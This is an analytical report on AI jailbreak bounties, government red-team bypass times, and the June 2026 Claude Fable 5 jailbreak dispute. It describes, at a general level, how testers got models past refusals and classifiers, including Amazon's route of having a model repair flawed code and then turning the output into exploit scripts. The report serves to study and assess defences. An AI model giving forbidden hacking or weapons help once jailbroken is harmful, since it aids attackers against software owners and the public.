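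Even at one find per 1,000 hours, 100 hobbyists who each spent five hours a week on a model would together find a universal jailbreak every two weeks on average.

These calculations assume that the system stayed the same, that everyone's hours of work are equally productive, and that the chance of success doesn't depend on earlier work, but none of these assumptions holds very well.

The first bounty's classifiers were tuned to refuse far more than those in the open challenge, and the ones Anthropic released in 2025 were looser still. A limit calculated for one system doesn't carry over to the next. Applying it to a looser system is least safe, and citing the first bounty as evidence about a commercial product does exactly that.

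The participants' skill also differed. Anthropic screened the bounty hunters, whereas anyone could enter the challenge. The experts who broke the third system in the table worked outside the bounty and had automated tools, so an hour of their work was clearly more productive than an average participant's. Such tools presumably improve along with AI models, so work that took 1,000 hours in 2024 may take far fewer today.

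The assumption that earlier work doesn't matter looks the least plausible. All four passes came in the last two days of the challenge. If the hours had been spread evenly over the week and success had been equally likely in each, the chance of that was about 0.7%. A better explanation is that people needed dozens of hours to learn how the classifiers behaved. The challenge's 3,700 hours average 11 per participant, and the first bounty's 4,720 average about 26 per active participant, but nobody passed the challenge in less than 33 hours. Many of the hours in both totals may have come from people who stopped long before they had a real chance. It would be more useful to know how many people kept going for 50 or 100 hours, and how many of them succeeded.

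### What the success criterion leaves out

On the day Anthropic published the first bounty's results, Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, said he was disappointed that the company had asked for a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps.

Anthropic's data partly support him. Together, the participants got passing answers to all ten questions, with four passing reports on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest. When Anthropic combined each person's reports, it found that even the best participant got answers as detailed as an unguarded model's to only six questions. It didn't combine different people's reports, although people who want to misuse a model can share jailbreaks.

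Anthropic replies that it examined the reports by hand and concluded that many high-scoring answers earned checklist points without giving the steps someone would need. It also argues that a novice needs dozens of answers and can't tell correct ones from wrong ones, so only a jailbreak that works reliably across the whole subject would help much.

To illustrate this, Anthropic imagines a project with many steps, in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. With ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time is about 0.6%. This assumes that failures are independent and that all steps are equally difficult, and Anthropic calls the model illustrative. A trained chemist who already knows eight of the ten steps has a 36% chance of getting detailed answers for the other two, so for them a partial jailbreak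 may be nearly as good as a universal one. Anthropic's argument is convincing for the novices its ASL-3 threshold is about, but much weaker as a claim about everyone who might misuse Claude.

Anthropic seems to accept something like this in cybersecurity. It published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks along with the July 2026 program. The scale treats breadth as important, but as only one of four factors, and Anthropic can raise the rating of a narrow jailbreak if its output is dangerous enough, such as a serious unknown flaw in widely used software.

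Anthropic now counts high-risk jailbreaks that fall short of universal in its biology bounties, which partly answers Willison's objection, but it has reduced the rewards for narrower ones to encourage people to look for universal ones. This makes sense if universal jailbreaks are the main danger, but it also means that a lack of reports of narrow jailbreaks is weak evidence that they are rare.

### Invitations and confidentiality

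Apart from the February 2025 challenge, nearly all of these programs have been closed to the general public. Anthropic said in 2024 and 2025 that it limited entry to give participants timely feedback. It also screens applicants for ethics, which suggests it limits entry partly because participants receive forbidden questions and practice breaking its safeguards. But limiting entry also excludes people the screening doesn't favor and those who don't want to work under the company's rules.

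One such rule is confidentiality. Participants in Anthropic's biology program must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the program exists and that they are in it, but without permission they may not reveal the questions, details of the classifiers, which models they tested, or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. OpenAI also requires a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic says its agreement is meant to protect the program's confidentiality. The case for secrecy is stronger for a working jailbreak than for a fixed one, though details of a fixed one could help someone find a similar jailbreak.

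The secrecy makes the results hard to check. Anthropic decides at its sole discretion which jailbreaks qualify for a reward, and participants who think it wrongly rejected theirs can't publish the evidence. A company could also announce only the bounties in which nobody succeeded. Anthropic has been more open, since its January 2026 paper reports five jailbreaks that passed on every question. But outsiders know about them only because Anthropic chose to publish the figures, about eight months after the ASL-3 report had mentioned only "several" methods.

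A company could fix much of this without revealing any jailbreak. Before a bounty starts, it could commit to publishing the hours spent, the number of participants and the number of qualifying finds, and it could let an outside referee with access to the reports confirm the count.

### Prizes

In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic defended the size of its prizes by calculating that a skilled person who finds a top-quality universal jailbreak in 50 hours earns $26,000, or $520 an hour. But bounty hunters don't know in advance whether they will win. The first bounty paid about $20 per hour of estimated work, and the open challenge about $15.

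The expected pay also falls as safeguards improve. If a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours on average, a $35,000 prize works out to $35 an hour, falling to $7 if it takes 5,000 hours. Unless prizes rise as fast as the difficulty, skilled people will spend their time on other work, and the developer will see fewer jailbreaks partly because fewer people are looking. Anthropic has raised its top prize from $15,000 to $35,000 since 2024 and OpenAI has doubled its own, which helps. Anthropic also accepts reports of universal jailbreaks that people spot on social media or public forums, so it doesn't rely only on bounty hunters who find jailbreaks themselves.

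Someone who finds a jailbreak could sell it to another buyer instead of claiming a bounty. Anthropic watches for signs of higher prices on the black market and says it might raise its rewards if it found them. Competition from other buyers is probably a bigger problem for hacking than for biological weapons, because criminals can make money from cyberattacks and can therefore afford to pay. Anthropic expects people who could profit from cyberattacks to be motivated to get around Fable 5's safeguards. A $35,000 prize might easily outbid the few people who want help with a biological weapon, but it would be small next to the proceeds of one successful ransomware attack on a large company.

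## What have government testers found, and how long did it take them?

The total hours spent on a bounty include those of many people who gave up early. UK AISI measures the effort needed to bypass safeguards more directly, by reporting how long its own experts took to find a universal jailbreak. Its testers pose as attackers, with the developer's cooperation, and try to get answers that the developer's policies forbid.

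The AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The institute had studied more than 30 AI systems in two years, but it doesn't say how many of them went through safeguard tests.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

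The report's best-known safeguard figure, a roughly 40-fold increase in the time an expert needed to break a system's safeguards, comes from two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. The institute attacked both with requests about biological misuse. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and exploit a flaw that was already public. On the second, the expert needed more than 7 hours and had to develop a new universal jailbreak.

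The institute names neither the systems nor their developers. It also found that two recent models can require very different amounts of expert time on the same kind of request, depending mostly on how much effort each company put into its defenses. So if the two systems came from different companies, some of the 40-fold gap may reflect a difference between companies rather than six months of progress.

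The two times also measure different kinds of work, since testers took ten minutes to obtain a jailbreak that somebody else had developed and seven hours to develop one. The more solid improvement is that public jailbreaks apparently no longer worked on the second system.

Luck could also explain part of the gap, since the institute seems to have timed one successful attack on each system. If search times again follow an exponential distribution and the two systems were equally hard to break, the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first only about 2.4% of the time. So the second system was probably harder to break, but the same assumption gives a 95% confidence interval from barely harder to about 1,600 times harder.

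The comparison covers only biological misuse, which the institute calls one of the most heavily defended areas. It counts how often the system complied with forbidden requests, and the institute warns that this doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar jailbreak, but it reports no measurement of this.

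### Where the improvement is missing

The AI Security Institute cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, "This progress is not universal." Some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find. Half a year later, FAR.AI's tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found similar variation among systems.

The institute often found that requests outside biology were much easier to jailbreak than biological ones in the same model. It gives two reasons. Developers may build an extra monitoring model for only one category of danger, which leaves the others less protected. A category with few legitimate uses is also easier to defend, because blocking it causes ordinary users little inconvenience. Hacking help has many legitimate uses, so the second reason suggests that cyber safeguards will usually be weaker than biological ones.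 The institute also found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to protect. A user can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off any monitoring, and the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Safeguards also do not improve automatically as models become more capable. The institute compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. The R² was 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness.

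### GPT-5.5

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, reports that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak drew out forbidden content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided, including in long sessions where the model carries out a task step by step. OpenAI doesn't say how many queries it provided.

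One jailbreak found in six hours gives only a rough estimate of the typical time. If the times are exponentially distributed, this result is compatible with an average anywhere from about 1.6 to 240 hours. It is strong evidence against a claim that such testers would need 1,000 hours, but it can't distinguish a system that usually takes three hours to jailbreak from one that usually takes 100.

OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards. UK AISI could not verify the final version because of "a configuration issue in the version provided". OpenAI doesn't explain the issue or mention a later check in its account of the test. It does say that the final launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its external red-teaming campaigns, but the card describes those campaigns separately from UK AISI's test.

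UK AISI's last finding on GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before OpenAI published the card was that it could defeat them in six hours. The fix may still be good, but UK AISI had not checked it, so the claim that the final version was much stronger depends on OpenAI and the testers it chose.

The biological safeguards did better. Expert red-teamers got the model itself to give forbidden answers after sustained effort, but OpenAI says its classifier identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. OpenAI doesn't say how long those experts worked.

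A jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would give an attacker useful hacking ability. UK AISI also tested that ability, using both a launch version of the model and a version that refused less. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. UK AISI judged that this might mean the model could attack small, poorly defended networks without human help, once someone has access to them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.5's abilities as well, but the card's safeguards chapter reports no test by that agency.

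### GPT-5.6

Three months later, UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI changed the system in response to its findings. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often needing only hours. Some of them let the model complete long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing attacks that exploit them. OpenAI doesn't report the number of rounds or the hours needed in each.

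These repeated finds are much stronger evidence than the single one for GPT-5.5. Suppose UK AISI found five jailbreaks in six hours each. The 95% interval for the average time to find one would then shrink to about 3 to 18 hours. The rounds also show that OpenAI's changes after each one didn't make the next jailbreak very hard to find, at least for these testers.

OpenAI says UK AISI's jailbreaks "appeared to preserve the model's capabilities" on public hacking benchmarks, but it publishes no scores. The closest evidence is that OpenAI's own best automated jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill, though that result may not apply to UK AISI's jailbreaks. Still, OpenAI had an incentive to report a large loss of skill, so the loss from UK AISI's jailbreaks was probably small.

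With the safeguards on, though, OpenAI's automated jailbreak solved only 10% of the benchmark tasks, despite the huge search behind it. The passage seems to mean that UK AISI's jailbreaks preserved the model's abilities on the guarded system. If so, a few experts with inside information did much better in hours than OpenAI's program, which would make a developer's automated search a poor guide to what skilled people can find.

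Four private firms also attacked GPT-5.6, and OpenAI says it mitigated all of their findings before launch. For UK AISI's findings, OpenAI says only that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks". That leaves open whether every fix succeeded, and OpenAI doesn't report that UK AISI checked the last ones.

UK AISI's finding is about hacking. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether the institute also attacked GPT-5.6's biological safeguards, so the finding neither supports nor undermines OpenAI's claims about them.

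### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The safeguards chapter of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no safeguard test by UK AISI. The chapter's outside evidence on cyber jailbreaks comes from four private firms, none of which found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own search did find some that got the model to help develop attacks, and OpenAI says it put mitigations in place.

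The firms' result is encouraging, but it doesn't give a bypass time because OpenAI doesn't say how many hours they worked. OpenAI also used different criteria for Astra than for GPT-5.6. For GPT-5.6, a first screen counted any attack that produced forbidden output on several examples. For Astra, OpenAI first asked whether a jailbreak got the model to do more of what the policies forbid, and then how much of its skill the model kept. The six hours for GPT-5.5 therefore can't be compared with anything in this chapter.

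UK AISI has published results on what Astra can do without safeguards. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra both completed the institute's most difficult simulated attack. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours to complete the test, which took five months to design, build and secure. The simulated network had no human defenders.

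This result doesn't measure how long a jailbreak of either model would take, but it changes how much protection a given bypass time provides. In April, six hours of work gave access to a model that finished a 32-step attack once in ten tries. Six hours spent jailbreaking a later model could give an attacker much more help, provided that the jailbreak left the model's skill intact. Bypass times would have to rise with each generation just to keep the effort needed to get a given amount of dangerous help from falling.

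### Why an attacker's time would differ

UK AISI's testers could see parts of GPT-5.6's safeguards that ordinary attackers can't. For tests of the model's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute further access, including prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the model with certain guardrails removed. It also switched off some mitigations and enforcement. A tester who can read why the monitor blocked a prompt knows what to change, while an attacker learns only that the prompt failed.

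Enforcement also slows attackers down. If an attacker's search sets off 200 blocks and the developer bans an account after every 20, the attacker needs ten accounts, and each ban gives the developer another chance to notice a pattern. If OpenAI has switched off enforcement for a tester, the tester's time doesn't include this delay. A jailbreak that works while some safeguards are off may fail against the complete system.

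Experience also reduces the time testers need. OpenAI says its private red-teamers build up knowledge over many launches. The same is presumably true of UK AISI, which had tested GPT-5.5 shortly before GPT-5.6. The six hours for GPT-5.5 don't include any time AISI's experts had spent learning on earlier systems, and a capable hacker who had never attacked a classifier would have to do that learning first.

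But attackers have advantages that UK AISI's testers lack. They can copy a jailbreak that someone shares, or make do with a narrow one. They can also keep trying for as long as the model is on sale, whereas UK AISI has to finish in time to be useful before launch.

Some attackers may also find an easier way to get past safeguards. The AI Security Institute says that permissive access, such as letting customers retrain a model on their own data, may create weaknesses that are difficult to fix, and that it often lacks such access in its own tests. It also says that the versions it tests sometimes have different safeguards from the public ones, which could make the times it reports too long or too short.

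Finally, expert hours leave out computer work. The private firms that tested GPT-5.6 combined human experts with automated methods. A tester who runs a search program overnight may record one hour of human work and twelve of machine time. As these programs improve, reported expert hours could fall even if the safeguards stay equally strong, so bypass times are much more informative if testers also publish what they spent on computing.

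### Is seven hours a lot?

The favorable reading of the test results is that every system can be jailbroken, but the best ones take much longer. The UK government took this view when it announced the Trends Report, acknowledging that every tested system remained vulnerable but saying that "huge strides are being made".

The institute argues that making jailbreaks slower to find is useful even if no safeguard is unbreakable. Developing a model with a given ability gets cheaper over time, so a dangerous ability will eventually spread whatever the leading companies do. Strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can delay that. The institute calls this delay an adaptation buffer, a period in which defenders know about the ability but malicious people can't yet easily use it. Defenders can use the time to repair software or strengthen public health measures.

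Safeguards on a model give defenders time only until another model offers the same ability with weaker safeguards. The Trends Report cites outside estimates that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months in 2025. If that gap holds for dangerous abilities, even perfect safeguards on a closed model would give defenders less than a year.

The objection to the favorable reading is that seven hours of expert work is cheap. At $520 an hour, the rate Anthropic calculated for a successful bounty hunter, it comes to about $3,600. A state intelligence agency or a successful ransomware gang could easily afford that. Even the novices Clymer and colleagues modeled, with less than $30,000 each, could pay it if they found an expert willing to sell.

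A state can employ people as good as UK AISI's and give them the time they need, although it gains less from a model because it already has skilled staff and its own tools. To stop a state, a developer would have to rely on vetting, monitoring and banning accounts.

For a lone novice who wants a biological weapon, the favorable reading is more convincing, but it depends on how much longer a novice would take than an expert, which none of these tests measured. If a novice needs 10 times as long, seven hours becomes 70, which is less than two weeks of full-time work. If the novice needs 100 times as long, it becomes 700 hours, or more than four months, and many would give up. The favorable reading also assumes the novice doesn't find a jailbreak that someone else has already posted.

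Criminal hackers are the hardest case for developers. They have money, some skill and a profit motive, and they want help with cyberattacks, where UK AISI still needed only hours to bypass safeguards in 2026. The 40-fold improvement the institute measured was in biology, and it has published no comparable gain for cyber safeguards. Safeguards that take a few hours to bypass give weak protection against these hackers unless the developer can also detect the jailbreak and cut off the people using it.

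## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was reported jailbroken after launch?

In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, and the US government responded by restricting the model. Anthropic then switched it off for everyone, three days after launch. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. Anthropic stood by its safeguards throughout, so the question is whether the jailbreak reports contradicted anything it had claimed about them.

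### What Anthropic claimed on 9 June

Anthropic released two versions of the same model that day. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards, went to a small group of vetted organizations that defend computer systems, in a program called Project Glasswing. Two months earlier, Anthropic had released its first model of this class only to that group. It hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". In the Fable 5 launch post, Anthropic described the model's safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release".

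Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities). When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers strict and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

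Anthropic cited the pre-launch bounty, which had produced no universal jailbreak, and tests by outside organizations. Those organizations had found no universal jailbreak for long hacking tasks "so far", although UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful cyber requests in single messages, some disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. Anthropic also ran hacking benchmarks on which the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, but nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those runs. When an automated attacker did try, Anthropic saw no successful jailbreaks on complex, realistic tasks, which suggests that some succeeded on simple ones.

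In the same post, Anthropic conceded that it is "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks". It aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

Many readers took away a simpler, stronger claim than Anthropic's post made. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), for example, described safeguards that "prevent everyday coders from using the model to hack infrastructure". A company that announces it has made a model "safe for general use" can expect people to read it this way.

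### Pliny the Liberator's claim

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots, along with a text they said contained Fable 5's internal instructions.

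Anthropic replied that Pliny had coaxed Fable 5 into continuing after it refused, which Anthropic called a well-known weakness of nearly all language models. It said this was not a jailbreak of the model's safety systems because Pliny had not got past the classifiers. It also said that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the posted answers, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got around the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

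In its reply, Anthropic defines a jailbreak narrowly, as a method that defeats the core safeguards and also gives meaningful help with something very dangerous. By that definition, a user who talks the model out of a refusal and gets a harmless answer hasn't jailbroken it. But Anthropic lists refusal training among Fable 5's defenses, so even by its own account Pliny got past one layer, which most people would call a jailbreak.

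The reported jailbreak doesn't contradict any of the launch claims, which were mostly about the classifiers and universal jailbreaks. Psychological manipulation isn't one of the three subjects the classifiers cover, so an answer about it can't show that a classifier failed. An answer about chemistry or hacking could, but judging it requires knowing which model wrote it. Anthropic says Fable 5 didn't write some of the answers, which is plausible because Opus 4.8 takes over whenever a classifier is triggered. Anthropic has the logs, but outsiders have only Pliny's screenshots and Anthropic's statement to go on.

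### The Amazon report and the directive

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 within days of its release, found a way past some of its cyber safeguards, and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models.

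Other accounts make the warning sound less accidental. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which doesn't report what the companies said.

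The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday, 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. Eastern call that it had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and was given no details of the threat. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or remove the model, and that "Dario refused", quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). Senior officials called the export controls a last resort, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

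The order is better documented because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including those living in the United States. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and disabled both models for all customers by 10 p.m., because it could not check users' nationality in real time and the order also covered its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the order gave no specific details of the national security concern.

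Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had ended without a deal by Tuesday. The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### What the researchers got from Fable 5

Amazon has said almost nothing in public about its findings. Its spokesperson said that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details of those discussions. What outsiders know about the report therefore comes mostly from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for reporting software flaws. Anthropic gave her the report privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the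 only outside expert who has read it.

By her account, the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source software with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused to review this code for security problems, but they still got it to repair the code. Then, in several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts that test the repairs.

Moussouris considers this routine defensive work, and says that preventing it would make the model worse at protecting software. Defenders find flaws, fix them and check the fixes every day. But Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same output to learn where the flaw is.

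About 100 security professionals, including people at Google, Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to drop the controls. They argued that models like Fable 5 are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that other models, some of them Chinese, can do similar work. According to Moussouris, her colleagues in the industry hadn't read the report. The signatures are good evidence that defenders need this kind of help, but little evidence about what Amazon found.

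The open letter is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view of the model. Anthropic says Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If the signatories are right that this ability isn't unique, Anthropic needed Fable 5's strict cyber safeguards less than it thought. If Anthropic is right, a serious jailbreak of Fable 5 would give attackers something they can't get elsewhere.

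### What the government feared

Herrera and Nolan report that officials maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Bessent had been leading the administration's response to Mythos largely because of the threat that cyberattacks could pose to the financial system. Financial Express also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the same jailbreak, though the basis for the suspicion is unclear. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this in their conversations and that it blocks access from inside China. That block would do little against a group connecting from elsewhere, but the suspicion is also weak evidence unless officials publish support for it.

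Some of the government's concerns predated the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite The Washington Post's reporting that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. The administration had also been feuding with Anthropic over how the Pentagon could use its models, although Sacks denied that the feud influenced the decision.

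The order also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had already lifted that model's cyber safeguards for vetted partners, so the Fable 5 jailbreak gave no new reason to restrict it. This suggests that the government was worried partly about who could use the underlying model, and that the severity of its response is poor evidence of how severe the jailbreak was.

Still, the government had a reasonable case for asking Anthropic to pause. Anthropic had kept this class of model from the public because of its hacking abilities, and safeguards were now the only barrier to misusing them. A company that works closely with both Anthropic and the government, and had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, said it had got past some of those safeguards. Officials couldn't know within a day how far the method reached. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never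 have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, and that Anthropic was "overly confident". But if Anthropic's account of the 90-minute deadline is accurate, the government gave it very little chance to answer a concern nobody had explained to it.

### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic gave its main replies in its statement of 12 June and, in more detail, in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

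It called the jailbreak narrow, which matches what Moussouris describes. But an attacker who could use Fable 5 only to find flaws could still search any software whose code they could get. So a narrow jailbreak of an ability that attackers use constantly might matter more than a broad one covering abilities they rarely need.

Anthropic's strongest reply is that weaker models could do the same things. In its tests, many other models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. All eight models that Anthropic lists, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the output in Amazon's report helped an attacker essentially no more than tools that were already available.

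Anthropic chose the models and ran these tests itself, but anyone with the report could check the result, because other people can use the same models. The larger problem is that the flaws were easy enough for weaker models to find. The comparison shows that the answers Amazon obtained were harmless, but it doesn't rule out that the same method could get Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

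Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos. Anthropic could test this properly by using the technique on Fable 5 with a set of very hard targets and comparing the score with Mythos 5's. OpenAI ran a similar comparison for its own best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6, but Anthropic hasn't published one for Amazon's technique.

Anthropic also argued that the jailbreak reached only into a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. By this argument, the jailbreak got past the classifiers only for requests within the margin, not for the dangerous ones they are meant to stop.

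Anthropic had said at launch that it tuned the classifiers cautiously, so it didn't invent this reply afterwards. But it didn't publish where the safety margin ends until after the jailbreak. Its post gives finding security vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, which is a step closer to harm than the margin, and building a chain of exploits as an example of a clearly harmful one. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify flaws and, once, to demonstrate an exploit, so by these examples they seem to have gone past the margin into the ambiguous area. Anthropic acknowledges that minor jailbreaks sometimes reach that far. The margin explains why the finding wasn't catastrophic, but it doesn't show that there was plenty of room left before clear harm.

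Anthropic's first statement was also less complete than its later one. On 12 June, it said that the technique had identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" in a demonstration, but didn't mention exploit code. Anthropic disclosed the exploit demonstration on 30 June. The code may be one of the test scripts that Moussouris describes, because people often test a repair by trying to trigger the flaw. Even so, a reader of the first statement would have thought that Fable 5 had only identified vulnerabilities.

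By the time the model returned, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts or variations it tested. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, as Moussouris had predicted when she wrote that any fix would weaken the model for defenders. She had also written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior, but Anthropic's figure suggests that the classifier blocks at least this way of eliciting it.

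Finally, Anthropic stressed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It repeated this on 30 June, adding that expert safety researchers were still attacking the model. FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5 for its security leaderboard supports this claim. However, the claim covers only the three weeks after launch, for most of which the model was offline, and it doesn't cover later versions. UK AISI's early progress towards a universal jailbreak is another reason for caution. Anthropic reported that progress at launch but left it out of its 12 June statement, where it said that no testers had yet found a universal jailbreak.

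### Who decided how serious it was

No independent body ruled on how serious Amazon's jailbreak was. The Commerce Department acted on an unpublished report. Anthropic judged the report minor, but it was defending its own product. Moussouris is a respected expert who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but Anthropic had approached her. Kahn also cites an unnamed source who said the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat". Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts", and that this action did not meet that standard.

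The closest thing to an independent assessment came from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is some evidence in Anthropic's favor, since the department that had imposed the controls had no obvious reason to flatter the company. But the wording is Anthropic's, comes without figures, and concerns the safeguards as a whole. Anthropic doesn't report what CAISI thought of the jailbreak itself or whether it confirmed the 99% figure.

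Anthropic acknowledged that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and that governments therefore have no agreed standard for when to act. Its draft severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, came only after its dispute with the government in June. The government was asking whether someone had got past the safeguards, and Anthropic kept answering that what they obtained was harmless. If both sides had accepted a standard beforehand, they would at least have had to argue about the same question.

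### Which launch claims the findings contradicted

Neither Pliny's nor Amazon's finding contradicts Anthropic's claims about tests done before the launch, and nobody has shown that Amazon's jailbreak was universal. Fable 5 refused every harmful request in the partner's test, but that test used single messages and techniques that were already public, whereas Amazon's researchers took several steps. The hacking benchmarks didn't measure resistance to jailbreaks because they involved no attempts to evade the safeguards.

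The findings also agree with Anthropic's admission that perfect protection is out of reach. Anthropic exaggerated slightly when it said on 12 June that it had "stated this clearly" at launch. It had been clear about universal jailbreaks, but it had mentioned narrow ones, the kind it was now defending itself over, only in a footnote contrasting them with universal ones.

Amazon's finding counts most against Anthropic's claim about cost. At launch, Anthropic said it wanted any remaining jailbreaks to be slow and costly. Amazon found one about two days after the launch, unless it had earlier access, and Anthropic described the bypass as relatively simple. Anthropic's launch statement came right after a sentence about universal jailbreaks, so Anthropic can fairly say that it meant only those. Three days later, it said that jailbreaks should be either narrow or very expensive, which is consistent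 with Amazon's finding. But on 30 June Anthropic wrote that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce". Amazon's jailbreak is a counterexample unless "successful" means only jailbreaks that reach the most harmful behavior.

Anthropic had also said that it would detect jailbreaks before anyone used them at scale. This case doesn't test that claim well, because Anthropic learned of the jailbreak from Amazon. Anthropic hopes to learn of many jailbreaks through such reports, but this one doesn't show that its monitoring would have caught a malicious user doing the same thing. There is no public evidence that anyone used the method at scale.

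Amazon's finding is only weak evidence against the claim that Fable 5 was safe enough to release, because that claim is about risk. If small, older models can produce the same output, attackers who copied Amazon's method on the same kind of code would have gained almost nothing. The finding would be important if the method also worked on much harder targets, but the published evidence doesn't settle whether it does. Even then, an attacker would have had to get past Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic now keeps 30 days of data from all customers of these models for that monitoring.

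The findings refute the version of the claim that many people believed. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) wrote that Fable 5's guardrails were meant to stop anyone from using it to create cyberattacks, and that people had bypassed them within days. Anthropic never promised that level of protection in its technical claims. But it had said it would release these abilities to everyone only once its safeguards could "reliably prevent misuse", and readers who took those words literally had good reason to feel misled.

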